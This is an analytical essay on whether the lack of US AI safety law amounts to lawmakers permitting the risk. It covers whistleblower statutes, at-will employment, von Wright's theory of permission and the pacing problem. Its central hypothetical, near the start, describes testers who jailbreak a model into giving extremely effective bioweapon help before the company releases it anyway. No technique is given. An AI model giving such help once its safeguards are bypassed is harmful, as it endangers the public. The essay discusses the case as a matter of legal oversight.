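# Does the absence of AI safety law mean lawmakers have permitted the risk?

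## The argument from silence, and the employee it leaves unprotected

Whistleblower laws forbid employers to punish workers who report wrongdoing through the proper channels. In the United States, most of these laws cover only reports of lawbreaking, so a worker who reports a danger that no law forbids usually has no protection. One defence of this limit, the argument from democratic deference, holds that an elected legislature decides which conduct is wrong, and that employees and courts should not treat conduct as forbidden when the legislature has not forbidden it. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models and the companies that build them, is a hard test for this argument because much of what those companies do falls under legislative silence, where no statute forbids it, requires it or expressly allows it.

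*How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), gives the case of a company that runs safety tests on a new model. With a little jailbreaking (wording requests to get around the model's safeguards), the testers get extremely effective help towards making a biological weapon. The company releases the model anyway. An employee who worked on the tests reports the danger to the government, and the company fires them for it. Suppose also that the release broke no law, and that the employee isn't covered by any of the few statutes that protect reports of danger as such, including California's SB 53, which postdates the guide. LawAI thinks it obvious that the law should protect this employee, but under the ordinary rules it does not.

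### At-will employment and the illegality requirement

An American employer does not normally need a reason to dismiss anyone. Under section 2922 of California's Labor Code, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*, either side may end a job that has no fixed term, at will, on notice to the other. Ali (2026), in *Filling in the Gap*, a note in the Georgetown Law Journal, counts forty-nine states that follow this rule, known as at-will employment. The exception is Montana. Tennessee's Supreme Court wrote in 1884 that employers may discharge workers "for good cause or for no cause, or even for bad cause". Campbell (2025), a current justice of that court, quotes the passage in a history of the doctrine in *Heather Smith v. BlueCross BlueShield of Tennessee (Concurring)*.

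So showing that the firing was unfair does not help the fired employee, who has to find an exception. Whistleblower statutes are the obvious place to look. For AI the important one is section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code, since most frontier developers have their headquarters in the state. According to FindLaw's text, it bars retaliation against an employee who takes information to a government agency, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate. But under the statute's illegality requirement, the employee must have "reasonable cause to believe" that the information discloses a violation of a statute, or a failure to comply with a rule or regulation.

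An employee who reasonably believes the release is illegal is protected even if that belief is wrong. A colleague who has checked the statutes and correctly concluded that it breaks no law loses that protection, even for disclosing the same test results about the same danger.

A similar condition appears in trade-secret law. Unpublished test results may well count as trade secrets, and section 1102.5 does not stop an employer from acting against an employee who breaches their confidentiality. Since 2016 a federal statute has given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer but, as LawAI points out, only if they do so to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An employee who reports a danger that breaks no law could therefore face a lawsuit, and conceivably prosecution, as well as dismissal.

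Workers in other industries have gone unprotected in the same way. Ali describes Catherine Coward, a psychiatric nurse in Georgia. After a patient attempted suicide, managers asked the staff on duty for statements, and Coward told her supervisor that severe understaffing had made the attempt possible. The hospital fired her. Her claim under Georgia's whistleblower statute failed because no Georgia law made understaffing a crime, and the court called it a matter of "internal policy". In Ohio, a dental assistant and a hygienist warned their employer about a dentist who often came to work hungover, had struck one patient's nerve and dropped a drill on another. Their statutory claim also failed, because Ohio's statute required a criminal offence and the court found none in what they had reported.

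The two Ohio women had another claim to fall back on. Courts in most states recognise a judge-made claim for wrongful discharge in violation of public policy, and theirs survived long enough to go towards trial. (Georgia does not recognise the claim, so Coward had no such fallback.) In California, the leading case on its limits is the state Supreme Court's *Gantt v. Sentry Insurance* (1992). Vincent Gantt, a sales manager, had backed a colleague's complaint of sexual harassment and lost his position for refusing to mislead the state's investigators. He won because a statute made it a crime to obstruct such an investigation. But the majority added that courts may not declare a public policy that has no basis in a constitution or a statute. Justice Kennard agreed that Gantt should win but objected to this limit. She wrote that nobody had raised the point and that the majority had got it wrong,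 because courts had for decades also drawn public policy from executive orders, regulations and codes of professional conduct.

A lawyer for the AI employee might try to meet the *Gantt* test by pointing to the laws against biological weapons, but a court might not accept the argument. Ali recounts a 2023 West Virginia case in which a cable technician reported co-workers for sabotaging the company's lines to earn overtime repairing them. He alleged that someone had died in a medical emergency while the lines were down. A state statute made the sabotage a crime, but the court still rejected his claim, reasoning that the statute dealt with a property offence and did not establish a substantial public policy.

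AI employees raised the problem themselves in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, on June 4, 2024. Thirteen people signed it, eleven of them current or former OpenAI staff and two with ties to Google DeepMind; six withheld their names. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed it. The signatories argued that companies hold much non-public information about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work, and have only weak duties to share it with governments. Without government oversight, they wrote, employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account. But confidentiality agreements kept them quiet, and whistleblower law did not help because it focused on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them "are not yet regulated". They called on the companies, not Congress,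 to end agreements that forbid criticism over risk, create an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent body, support a culture of open criticism, and not retaliate against people who go public after other channels have failed.

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), academics advising California's governor, identified the same gap a year later in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. They noted that a company could release a model in breach of its own safety policy, and despite clear risk, without violating any existing law. In August 2026, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) found in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that most state whistleblower laws still covered only reports of legal violations and that the federal bills for AI workers were still pending.

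The signatories' phrase "not yet regulated" favors one side, because "yet" implies that lawmakers are late. Someone who believes in democratic deference would drop "yet" and say that lawmakers have left these risks unregulated, as they are entitled to.

### The argument in four steps

Judges who keep the exceptions narrow usually argue that the legislature should decide whether to widen them. The majority in *Gantt* wanted courts to show "due deference to the judgment of the legislative branch" because it feared that judges would mistake their own preferences for public policy. Campbell would have courts consider leaving any new exceptions to the legislature. She listed Tennessee statutes that already let workers sue over dismissals involving discrimination, jury service or a refusal to keep silent about illegal activity. She concluded that the legislature knows how to create such a claim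 "when it wants to", which treats a missing protection as evidence that the legislature chose not to provide it.

Applied to the AI case and set out in full, the argument runs:

1. In a democracy, the legislature decides which conduct is wrong.
2. The legislature has not forbidden a company to release a model with test results like these.
3. So the release counts as acceptable.
4. So a report of the release reveals no wrong, and needs no protection.

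The case stipulates that no law forbids the release. There are good reasons to let the legislature decide, because few people would want a company's staff, or a single judge, to overrule elected lawmakers who had examined a question and settled it. The disputed step is the one from "not forbidden" to "acceptable". A lawyer can look up whether a statute forbids something, but calling it acceptable is a judgment, and in an argument about democracy it matters whether the legislature ever made that judgment.

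The judges do not take this step. The California Supreme Court held that courts may not create a public policy where the constitution and the statutes offer none, but it did not hold that lawmakers approve of whatever they have left alone. One can defend the illegality requirement as a rule about the proper role of courts. The *Gantt* majority offered the practical reason that employers can be expected to know what is in the statutes, so a company that stays within the law has nothing to fear from such suits. That is a reason for judges to hold back even if the legislature has never considered the matter, so it does not support the claim that the release was acceptable.

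### Weak and strong permission

The disputed step moves between two senses of permission that the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright distinguished in *The Analysis of Norms*, a chapter of *Norm and Action* (1963). An act has weak permission if the authority has no rule against it. It has strong permission if the authority has also brought it under a rule, which means, roughly, that the authority has considered the act and decided to allow it.

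Suppose a town park's notice board, painted in 1985, forbids cycling and ball games. A teenager who flies a drone there breaks no rule and has weak permission. The following year, the town council hears complaints about drones, takes advice on the risk of injury, and votes to allow them on weekday mornings, which gives the teenager strong permission. The park warden can't issue a fine in either year. But if a neighbour writes to the council to warn that the drones will hurt somebody, the council can reply that it weighed and accepted that risk only after the vote. Before the vote, the letter might have been the first it had heard of the matter.

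Von Wright once held that permission was just the absence of a prohibition, but he gave up that view because nobody can list all possible acts. New skills and institutions make new kinds of act possible, and only then can a lawgiver ask whether to allow them. His example was that nobody could get drunk before people learned to distil alcohol. Beer and wine are older than distilling, but this mistake doesn't affect his argument. He added that every authority leaves many acts on which it never takes a position. Releasing a general-purpose program that can coach a stranger through making a biological weapon is clearly a new kind of act.

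A lawyer might reply that in a free country the law permits whatever it does not forbid, so the release has full permission after all. Von Wright anticipates this in his chapter. The maxim may only limit whom the state can punish, which leaves open the merits of what they did. Or it may be a real rule of the legal system that permits everything not already forbidden. Von Wright called a system with such a rule "closed" because it has no gaps, so the rule permits even a brand-new act. That is strong permission in form, but it does not help the deference argument much. A blanket rule covers acts its makers never imagined, so it is no evidence that anybody weighed this one.

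Strong permission also comes in degrees. The weakest is toleration, in which the authority undertakes not to interfere but does not promise to stop others from interfering. The permission becomes what von Wright called a right only when the authority also forbids others to interfere. A legislature could therefore have considered the release and decided to tolerate it without deciding whether an employee may warn the government.

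The deference argument above therefore requires strong permission that lawmakers gave deliberately. If the company has only weak permission, it does not follow that the release was acceptable, and anyone who wants to leave the employee unprotected needs another reason to defer.

### Why lawmakers might be silent

The kind of permission frontier AI companies have depends a good deal on why the law is silent. AI employees' advocates most readily explain the silence by saying that technology changes faster than the law. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, compare AI with the file-sharing service Napster. When Napster started in 1999, nobody could say for certain whether it was legal, and by the time courts had ruled, successors with slightly different technology had appeared. Courts at first found these successors lawful, and the Supreme Court did not reverse those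 rulings until 2005.

Lobbying may also explain the absence of a law. Bloomberg Tax's *AI Workers Seek Whistleblower Cover to Expose Emerging Threats* (2024) reported on a California safety bill that would have protected AI workers who spoke out. The tech industry and prominent Democrats, including Nancy Pelosi, opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it as too stringent. Industry pressure may have killed it, but Newsom may also have vetoed it because he thought it was a bad bill.

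Lawmakers may also have been unsure what to think. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledged that experts disagree about how likely the severe harms are. Uncertainty is the hardest of the three causes to classify, because an unsure legislature may put the question off without judging it, or may deliberately decide to wait.

People who take these causes seriously still disagree about what follows. Some hold that lawmakers who know of a risk and leave it alone have chosen to permit it. Others answer with the pacing-problem argument, that lawmakers have lacked the time and knowledge to judge, or the non-decision argument, that powerful interests have kept the question from a real vote. Some would grant that the legislature has decided nothing and would defer to it anyway.

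## The case that silence is a decision to permit

Suppose the town council with the drone problem never holds its vote. The councillors hear the complaints, take advice on the risk of injury, discuss it at three meetings and then turn to other business. When the neighbour's letter arrives, the park warden replies that the council knows about the drones and tolerates them. That is a reasonable guess, because the councillors had the facts and the time to act, and would probably have passed a ban if they had thought it worth the trouble.

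The best case for reading legislative silence as deliberate permission is that lawmakers knew of the risk and had the power and the chance to act, but held back. The best explanation is that they thought a rule would do more harm than good. If so, their silence is evidence of that judgment, and the argument for deferring to lawmakers can rest on deliberate permission even though no statute grants it.

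The view that silence is a decision to permit is partly right, because people who oppose a new rule usually get their way when the legislature does nothing. If only written permissions counted, legislators who studied a proposed AI law and concluded it was a mistake would have to pass a second law saying so before anyone had to respect that conclusion.

### What the inference needs

Lawmakers plainly know about the risks of frontier AI in general terms. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described the industry urgently warning about the harm its own products might do, while Washington was in no rush to respond. But an employee's report usually concerns something narrower. The council may know about drones without knowing that one model sheds its rotors. A senator may have thought hard about whether AI could help people make biological weapons without knowing that testers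 at one company had just got extremely effective help from a model due for release. So the premise that lawmakers know about the risk is weakest for facts that only an insider could report.

Congress also has the power to act, since the Constitution lets it regulate commerce between the states, but it is less clear whether it has had the chance. An essay on congressional inaction published by the Federalist Society, a conservative and libertarian legal group, describes the "vetogates" where a bill can be blocked. A committee chair can keep it off the agenda, a party leader can refuse it a floor vote, a minority of senators can filibuster it, and the president can decline to sign it. A majority that wanted a rule but never got to vote on one did not choose to leave the risk unregulated.

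The last step, concluding that permission best explains lawmakers' silence, requires showing that other explanations are less likely. Justice Antonin Scalia listed them in a 1987 dissent, which the essay quotes, after his colleagues had read Congress's failure to amend a statute as agreement with their earlier ruling on it. He wrote that inaction may mean Congress approves of the status quo, but it may also mean that members cannot agree on a change, do not know about the problem, do not care, or are afraid to act. Showing that lawmakers knew of the risk rules out ignorance, and showing that they could have held a vote makes deadlock less likely. Neither rules out indifference or fear, because a legislator can understand a danger and still prefer that somebody else take the blame for it.

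To answer those two, people who infer permission from silence need evidence of why lawmakers have not acted. They usually cite a doctrine about new technology and a precedent from the early internet.

### Permissionless innovation

The doctrine of permissionless innovation holds that people should be free by default to try new technologies, and that government should deal with harms as they appear instead of demanding proof of safety first. Its best-known advocate is Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. Testifying at a House subcommittee hearing, *AI at a Crossroads*, Thierer (2025) contrasted a European habit of regulating first with an American habit of trying first. He argued that European rules treat entrepreneurs as guilty of some theoretical future crime until they prove their innocence, and that the paperwork falls hardest on small firms. According to the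 R Street Institute's *Testimony in Review*, he also recommended permissionless innovation for AI by name at another House hearing in April 2025.

The doctrine explains why a legislator might take a risk seriously and still not regulate it. Anyone who writes rules for a technology before it is in use has to guess at the harms. A wrong guess can keep useful products off the market, and hardly anybody notices the loss because the products never existed. Meanwhile, general law still applies. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, argued in a September 2025 op-ed, *Will AI's Future be American?*, that state rules written specially for AI are needless duplication because criminal, tort, contract, child-safety and consumer-protection laws already govern it.

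This is a respectable reason for passing no AI statute, but it fits badly with the deference argument. A lawmaker who counts on lawsuits to deal with harm has decided that a company may release a model without asking first, and may have to answer for the results. That does not mean the lawmaker has found the release of a dangerous model acceptable. If the model in LawAI's example did help somebody build a weapon, a jury might well find that releasing it was negligent. Permissionless innovation is a view about when the law should examine conduct and who should have to prove what, so someone can hold it and still think a particular release was reckless.

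The doctrine also works best where early harms are small enough to learn from. Thierer's 2014 book *Permissionless Innovation* makes an exception where someone can make a compelling case that an invention will do serious harm, and test results like those in LawAI's example could be part of such a case. Dean Ball, a policy researcher who also distrusts a central AI regulator, thinks the frontier needs different treatment because dangerous new capabilities are likely to appear there first, when society is least prepared for them. Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a statute that would let developers submit to government-authorised private inspectors in return for protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. In his testimony, Thierer left room for new federal transparency or liability rules, and wanted the federal Center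 for AI Standards and Innovation to oversee the safety of frontier models. So even people who favour light regulation do not generally think that frontier AI should go without oversight.

People also disagree about whether regulatory restraint produces the innovation its supporters promise. A Lawfare analysis of Cruz's plans suggested that some direct constraints on AI companies might increase public trust and adoption.

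### Two cases of written restraint

Defenders of restraint often appeal to the early internet, which is better evidence for their case because officials announced that they were holding back and explained why. On July 1, 1997, the Clinton White House published *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, which advised governments that knowing "when not to act" was at least as important as knowing when to act. Eighteen federal agencies had worked on it under Ira Magaziner, a senior adviser to the president. According to a law firm's newsletter, *Administration Calls For No New Tax Or Regulation Of Internet* (1997), Magaziner described the Framework as a commitment by government not to act.

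The Framework's reasons were that the private sector had driven the internet's growth and that business models were changing so quickly that regulations were "likely to be outmoded by the time they are finally enacted". People now cite similarly rapid change to argue that lawmakers have not had time to decide about AI, but in 1997 the administration treated it as a reason to choose restraint. Rapid change therefore does not by itself show that nobody made a choice.

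The administration's restraint also had conditions, which varied by subject. For electronic payments, it rejected detailed rules in the near term and preferred to monitor experiments case by case, but conceded that industry self-regulation might not be enough in the long run. On privacy, it preferred industry codes but promised to re-evaluate the policy if they failed to protect people. It was more worried about companies collecting information from children, and warned that government might have to step in. Clinton's covering *Memorandum on Electronic Commerce* (1997) told agency heads to report on progress every six months. By 1997, then, the administration had considered online privacy and said publicly what would make it reconsider its policy.

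Congress had gone further the year before, when it enacted Section 230 as part of the Telecommunications Act of 1996. It was responding to a 1995 New York court ruling that the online service Prodigy could be liable as a publisher for what a user posted, partly because Prodigy screened its message boards. Under Section 230, courts may not treat an online service as the publisher of material that someone else provides. The section also protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith, overrides inconsistent state law, and leaves federal criminal law and intellectual property law in place. Congress included in it a policy of keeping the internet's free market clear of government regulation.

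Section 230 is about as close as American technology law comes to strong permission in von Wright's sense. Lawmakers knew that a court had just attached liability to a particular kind of conduct, and they made a rule that protected it. They did more than tolerate the conduct, because they also stopped injured users and state legislatures from interfering. The 1997 Framework set out a considered policy of restraint, but it was weaker because it could not stop a state from regulating or a customer from suing.

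Neither has a counterpart in Congress's silence on frontier AI. By Justice Campbell's reasoning about Tennessee's legislature, Congress knows how to explicitly permit a new technology when it wants to, and it has not done so for the release of a model that can help with biological weapons. This is also an argument from silence, so it is weak on its own. But someone who finds Campbell's reasoning persuasive about employees has to explain why it fails for companies.

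### The Speaker's reasons

Cruz has applied the historical argument to AI most fully. In his op-ed he praised leaders of both parties who "consciously chose" restraint thirty years ago. At a Senate hearing in May 2025 with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, he said that Congress "chose to deregulate" in the Telecommunications Act, according to a transcript on the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025).

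On September 15, 2026, after a series of dire warnings from the industry, House Speaker Mike Johnson made the clearest statement about the gravest risks. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Johnson called fears of AI wiping out humanity overstated. He said that the companies "can self-police" and should slow down if they want to, but that a moratorium on AI development would make the United States lose its edge over China.

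The inference from silence to permission fits Johnson well. He had heard the warnings, he led a chamber that could have acted, and he explained his position by weighing costs against benefits. But the rule he weighed was a moratorium. Someone could agree with his reasoning and still want a law requiring companies to report alarming test results, since such a law need not slow development much.

Johnson's colleagues gave other explanations the same day. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, was working on an AI bill with a Democrat, Amy Klobuchar, and did not know whether it would advance. John Barrasso, his deputy, saw no proposal ready for a vote and mentioned the short calendar. Cruz, who was helping with Thune's bill, wondered whether the parties could agree. On Scalia's list, Johnson's reason counts as approval of the status quo, while the three senators were mostly describing a failure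 to agree on how to change it. The absence of a statute does not, by itself, show which of these reasons explains it.

Two weeks later even Johnson sounded less settled. In Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), he promised that lawmakers would keep assessing and deliberating, and Cruz, who was blocking a Democratic safety bill, warned against legislating "hastily". Both men were giving reasons to wait. The Clinton administration also waited on some subjects, but it had said what it would watch for and what would make it reconsider. Johnson gave no such test in Roll Call's report, so it is hard to tell whether he had accepted the risk or put off thinking about it.

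### Who has to have decided

Even if Johnson had made up his mind, a Speaker's view is not a decision by Congress, which makes law when both houses pass the same bill and the president signs it or Congress overrides a veto. The 1997 precedent was not a decision by Congress either. Clinton addressed his memorandum to the heads of executive agencies, and a later president could have withdrawn it with another memorandum. In remarks that the Senate Commerce Committee published as *We Must Do Both*, Cruz said that Clinton "signed into law an executive order" on light-touch regulation, which makes an instruction to officials sound like a statute. Congress did not treat it as binding, and in 1998 passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which regulated one of the areas where the Clinton administration had hoped, in the Framework, that industry would regulate itself.

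A defender can reply that legislatures always work through leaders. Members of the House elect the Speaker, and a majority of them can force a bill to the floor by signing a discharge petition. If they know Johnson's view and leave him in charge of the agenda, perhaps they have adopted it. This argument has some merit, because their inaction suggests that no majority cared enough about AI rules to override him. But members choose a Speaker for his position on everything from taxes to immigration, and those in his own party suffer politically for going around him. A member might think frontier AI is badly under-regulated and still decide not to fight him on it.

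The president's veto raises a similar problem. After the November 2026 elections, Londono (2026) wrote for the libertarian Cato Institute, in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, that members of the incoming Congress had an appetite for heavy-handed AI regulation, but that any bill would have to survive a veto from an administration that preferred a light touch. If majorities in both houses came to want a safety law but lacked the two-thirds needed to override a veto, silence would continue against the judgment of most legislators. One might still defer to the outcome because the veto is part of the constitutional process, but not because the legislature had weighed the risk and accepted it.

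Advocates of restraint still ask Congress to legislate, as though its silence had not settled the matter. Cruz conceded in his op-ed that executive orders "can only go so far" and that lawmakers must pass legislation. Thierer opened his testimony by urging Congress to act promptly, and asked it to preempt state rules on frontier labs, meaning to override them with federal law. They have good reason to ask, because states can generally forbid what federal law leaves alone. A national decision to leave frontier companies free would have to stop states from restricting them.

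### Permission to release and permission to punish

Even if the defender is right that Congress considered the risks of frontier AI, and that a majority of its members decided on good grounds to leave companies free to release their models, it would not follow that they had decided a company may fire an employee for telling the government about a release. Von Wright's account of toleration already allows lawmakers to permit the release without permitting the firing. Permissionless innovation gives them a reason to do so, because a government that means to deal with harms as they appear has to find out about them.

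The advocates' own proposals also require officials to get information from companies. The 1997 Framework's plan to watch payment experiments, and to revisit privacy if industry codes failed, depended on officials learning what was happening inside companies. Cruz's proposed SANDBOX Act would let AI developers apply for two-year waivers from federal rules that hinder them. In exchange, they would have to mitigate the risks and regularly disclose unanticipated incidents to the agency. Johnson's self-policing needs a similar check, because outsiders can't easily tell whether a company polices itself or only says it does.

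A good reply is that legislatures have considered whistleblowing as a subject of its own many times and have mostly chosen to protect only reports of lawbreaking. California's lawmakers wrote that limit into section 1102.5. On this view, the fired employee is unprotected because lawmakers deliberately limited the rule, not because the law is silent.

This is a stronger argument than the claim that the release was acceptable, and it needs no judgment about AI. But anyone who makes it has to explain the purpose of the boundary. Lawmakers may have deliberately excluded reports of dangers that no law covers because they thought such reports too vague or too easy to abuse. Or they may have assumed that anything really dangerous would already be illegal. That assumption is fairly safe in an industry with many safety regulations, and much less safe in one that does not have them yet. The text of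 section 1102.5 fits both explanations, so the argument still depends on what lawmakers had in mind.

A defender might add that whistleblower protection is itself a rule for the industry, and that a lawmaker who wanted no new burdens on AI would not want this one either. Such protection does have drawbacks. Companies might run fewer tests, or write less down, if they feared that staff would take the results to an agency. Officials might use a report to pressure a company they had no legal power to stop. Lawmakers could reasonably decide that these drawbacks were too great. But Johnson's worry about losing ground to China is about delay, and a company could still release its model on schedule after a protected report, so lawmakers would have to weigh these drawbacks separately.

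## The pacing-problem argument: lawmakers have lacked the time and knowledge to judge

The pacing-problem argument holds that the absence of law on frontier AI doesn't show that lawmakers have permitted the risk, because they have lacked the time and knowledge to judge it. Similarly, if a town's 1985 notice board didn't mention drones, that wouldn't show that the council approved of them, since nobody in town had ever seen one. A model that can help with a biological weapon is new, and the first people to learn of one are likely to work for the company that built it. On this view, an employee who reports its release isn't second-guessing the legislature, which hasn't yet considered the question.

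Advocates for AI workers often make the pacing-problem argument. National Law Review's *An AI Whistleblower Bill is Urgently Needed* (2025) pointed out that ChatGPT only appeared in November 2022, and attributed the lack of protection to legislation falling behind the technology.

### How the law falls behind

Two writers gave the idea much of its present form. Larry Downes, who writes about business and technology, called it the Law of Disruption. Thierer quotes his 2009 version in an essay on the blog Technology Liberation Front (2018): "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally". Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, added that legislatures, agencies and courts are slowing down while technology speeds up. In *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), he applied the argument to AI and recommended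 soft law, meaning industry standards, codes of conduct and other commitments that courts do not enforce. He conceded that soft law might be the worst form of governance "except for all the others".

Some people who agree that technology changes faster than law do not want lawmakers to hurry. Downes, in *Managing the Big Bang*, complained about laws that "delay and deflect disruptive change". Thierer wrote that many supporters of innovation would see the pacing problem as a benefit.

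In LawAI's example, the delay would build up in stages. At first, only the company's testers know about the capability. Outsiders notice the danger later, through an accident, a leak or their own experiments with the released model. Lawmakers then have to learn about it, but they can deal with only a fraction of the problems before them in any session, and they often take up a technical one only after a disaster. Next, somebody has to draft a bill that sets out which models it covers and what their developers must do, and the bill has to get through committees, both houses and the president. By then the company may have released several more models, and the bill's definitions may fit only the old ones.

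Congress has written rules that went out of date even in air pollution, a field that moves much more slowly than AI. In 1990 it set increasingly strict requirements for states with smoggy air and tied them to the ozone limit then in force, although the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to review that limit every five years. After the agency changed the limit in 1997, the requirements no longer made sense, and a good deal of litigation followed.

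The early stages matter most for the deference argument because, until lawmakers learn about a capability, the law is the same whether they would later approve of its release or ban it. The absence of a law during that time is therefore no evidence of either view, and the legislature has made no decision for anyone to defer to.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Even a legislature that moved quickly would face a difficulty that David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described in 1980. While a technology is young, people can still control it, but they don't know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time they do know, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

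Parson, in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, explains that a technology gets harder to control as people build businesses and habits around it, because they then resist restrictions. He writes that society put millions of dirty cars on the road before it started cleaning them up.

The dilemma makes silence hard to interpret both early and late. Early on, lawmakers may say nothing because they don't know about the harm. Later they may know about it and dislike it, but find it too hard to change course. Late silence is closer to a decision, since somebody has at least weighed how hard it would be to change course. But that difficulty is partly a result of the earlier delay. If a drone club builds a clubhouse and a landing pad in the park while the council is still looking into complaints, a ban will be much harder to pass, and the council's failure to pass one will be weaker evidence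 that the councillors think drones are safe.

Taken literally, the dilemma would make it impossible to regulate any new technology. Parson argues that experience refutes this, because industrial democracies have cut many kinds of pollution and kept flying and nuclear power very safe. Regulators do well when a new technology does harm in a familiar way. The fumes from a new kind of engine, for example, follow the same chemistry as those from older ones. Regulators also do well with airliners and reactors, which can fail in complicated ways, because competent organisations run them and can build in several layers of protection. They have more trouble with newly discovered kinds of risk, and with technologies whose capabilities are broad and hard to define.

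Frontier AI has some features of each group. Only a few companies build the most capable models, which should make them easier to supervise, and a biological weapon is a familiar kind of harm. But a general-purpose model can acquire a dangerous skill that nobody designed it to have and that legislators would struggle to define in a statute. Parson also qualifies the good record on pollution by saying that letting control fall behind and then catch up works only if the damage in the meantime is neither sudden nor irreversible. An epidemic that someone started with a model's help could be both sudden and irreversible.

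### Choosing to wait

Lawmakers who reach the question may still put it off because they are unsure of the answer. Technology Liberation Front's *Three Short Responses to the Pacing Problem* (2018) compares regulation to an investment that a firm can make now or later. It draws on the economists Bronwyn Hall and Beethika Khan, who observed that a firm considering a new technology chooses between adopting it now and deferring the decision.

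A small example shows why it can be sensible to defer. Suppose a safety rule would completely prevent some harm, but would cause a loss of 10 units through delayed or abandoned products. There is a one-in-four chance that the danger is real, and a real danger would do 30 units of damage without the rule. The loss is 10 if lawmakers pass the rule now, and 7.5 on average if they never pass it. Suppose also that they can find out within a year whether the danger is real, and that a real danger would do only 4 units of its damage in that year. If they wait, and pass the rule only if the danger is real, the average loss is a quarter of 14 (4 from the damage and 10 from the rule), or 3.5, which is lower than with either alternative.

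That result depends on both assumptions about the year. If lawmakers learn nothing during it, they face the same choice with the same odds afterward, so the delay gains them nothing. If a real danger does all its damage in the first year, waiting leads to a loss of 7.5, the same as never acting.

A legislature that waits for these reasons has decided to postpone the question, and people who believe in democratic deference should respect that decision. A judge who invented the rule in the meantime would be overriding the legislature's choice about timing. But the legislature has not found the release acceptable, because it is still waiting to learn whether the release is acceptable. It also has a good reason to want the employee's report, since waiting is useful only if lawmakers learn something while they wait.

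Postponing a judgment leaves open what should happen in the meantime. In 2002 the President's Council on Bioethics, an advisory body, recommended that cloning human embryos for research stop for four years while lawmakers decided. It preferred this moratorium to a permanent ban partly because an expiry date would keep either side from clinging to the status quo. When a legislature instead postpones a question by passing nothing, the conduct usually stays lawful, but it has only weak permission.

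Officials who are waiting to judge can say so, as the Clinton administration did about online privacy. California's regulators did so in 1990, when they required carmakers to start selling zero-emission vehicles in model year 1998. They did not know whether the technology would be ready, so they scheduled a review every two years, and they later revised the requirement several times.

### Railways, telephones and computer crime

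Margan, in *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 1*, an article for actuaries, treats some delay between an innovation and the rules for it as normal, and reserves the term "pacing problem" for unreasonably long lags. Advocates often use history to show that long lags are common. Poppy Alexander, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers, gave three examples in Bloomberg Tax's *AI Whistleblowers Can't Carry the Burden of Regulating Industry* (2025). Two of her dates need correcting, and the history behind all three examples supports the pacing argument less than it first appears to.

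Congress passed the Interstate Commerce Act in 1887, eighteen years after the transcontinental railroad opened, though Alexander wrote that the gap was a decade. But lawyers and legislators were dealing with railways long before 1887. Bennett Moses (2007) notes in *Recurring Dilemmas* that two treatises on railway law were in print by 1858, covering property rights over track, the compulsory purchase of land, and liability for injuries to passengers and employees. Illinois and other Midwestern states regulated railway rates in the 1870s. In October 1886 the Supreme Court held that states could not regulate rates for journeys across state lines, and Congress, which had debated the subject for years, passed the Act within four months.

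The length of the lag for telephones depends on which law one counts as the first regulation. Alexander observed that telephone companies were worth a fortune years before the Federal Communications Commission existed. Congress created the Commission in 1934, fifty-eight years after Bell patented his telephone in 1876. But Congress had already put interstate telephone service under the agency that regulated the railways in 1910, which makes the lag thirty-four years.

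Alexander wrongly dated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to 1984. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026), which argues for general law over rules for particular technologies, Congress passed its first computer-crime provisions in 1984, as part of a larger crime bill, and amended them with the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 1986. Senator Abraham Ribicoff had introduced a bill on the subject in 1977, so members of Congress had known about the problem and had a draft to work from for at least seven years before they passed a law.

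These lags show how long Congress took to act, but not why. State legislatures were regulating railways for much of the time that Congress was not, and members of Congress introduced a computer-crime bill years before Congress passed one. Ignorance may have contributed to each delay, but anyone who cites the lags as evidence of it has to rule out the other causes.

The 1986 Act also shows the risk of legislating early. Congress was thinking of sophisticated criminals who broke into computerised files. Ten years later it extended the Act to practically any computer connected to the internet, and as office computers became common, the Act could be read to make it a crime to check personal email at work against an employer's policy. The Supreme Court rejected that reading only in 2021, in *Van Buren v. United States*, the case of a police officer who had searched a licence-plate database for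 private reasons. The majority worried that the government's reading would criminalise embellishing a dating profile. Justice Clarence Thomas objected in dissent that modern uses of computers don't show what Congress found plausible in the 1980s. Judges find it hard to infer Congress's view of new conduct even from a statute, and will find it harder without one.

### AI and the two-year Congress

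A Congress lasts two years, and any bill that has not become law by the end expires. The current Congress began in January 2025. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill to protect AI whistleblowers that May, and it had not passed as of August 2026.

AI changes a great deal in that time. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures the length of a software task by how long it takes a skilled person. In March 2025 it reported that the length of task leading models could complete half the time had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate the length grows almost elevenfold in two years, and progress has not slowed since the report. A senator who studied the leading models when this Congress opened and votes on a bill as it closes will be voting on models that can do far longer tasks.

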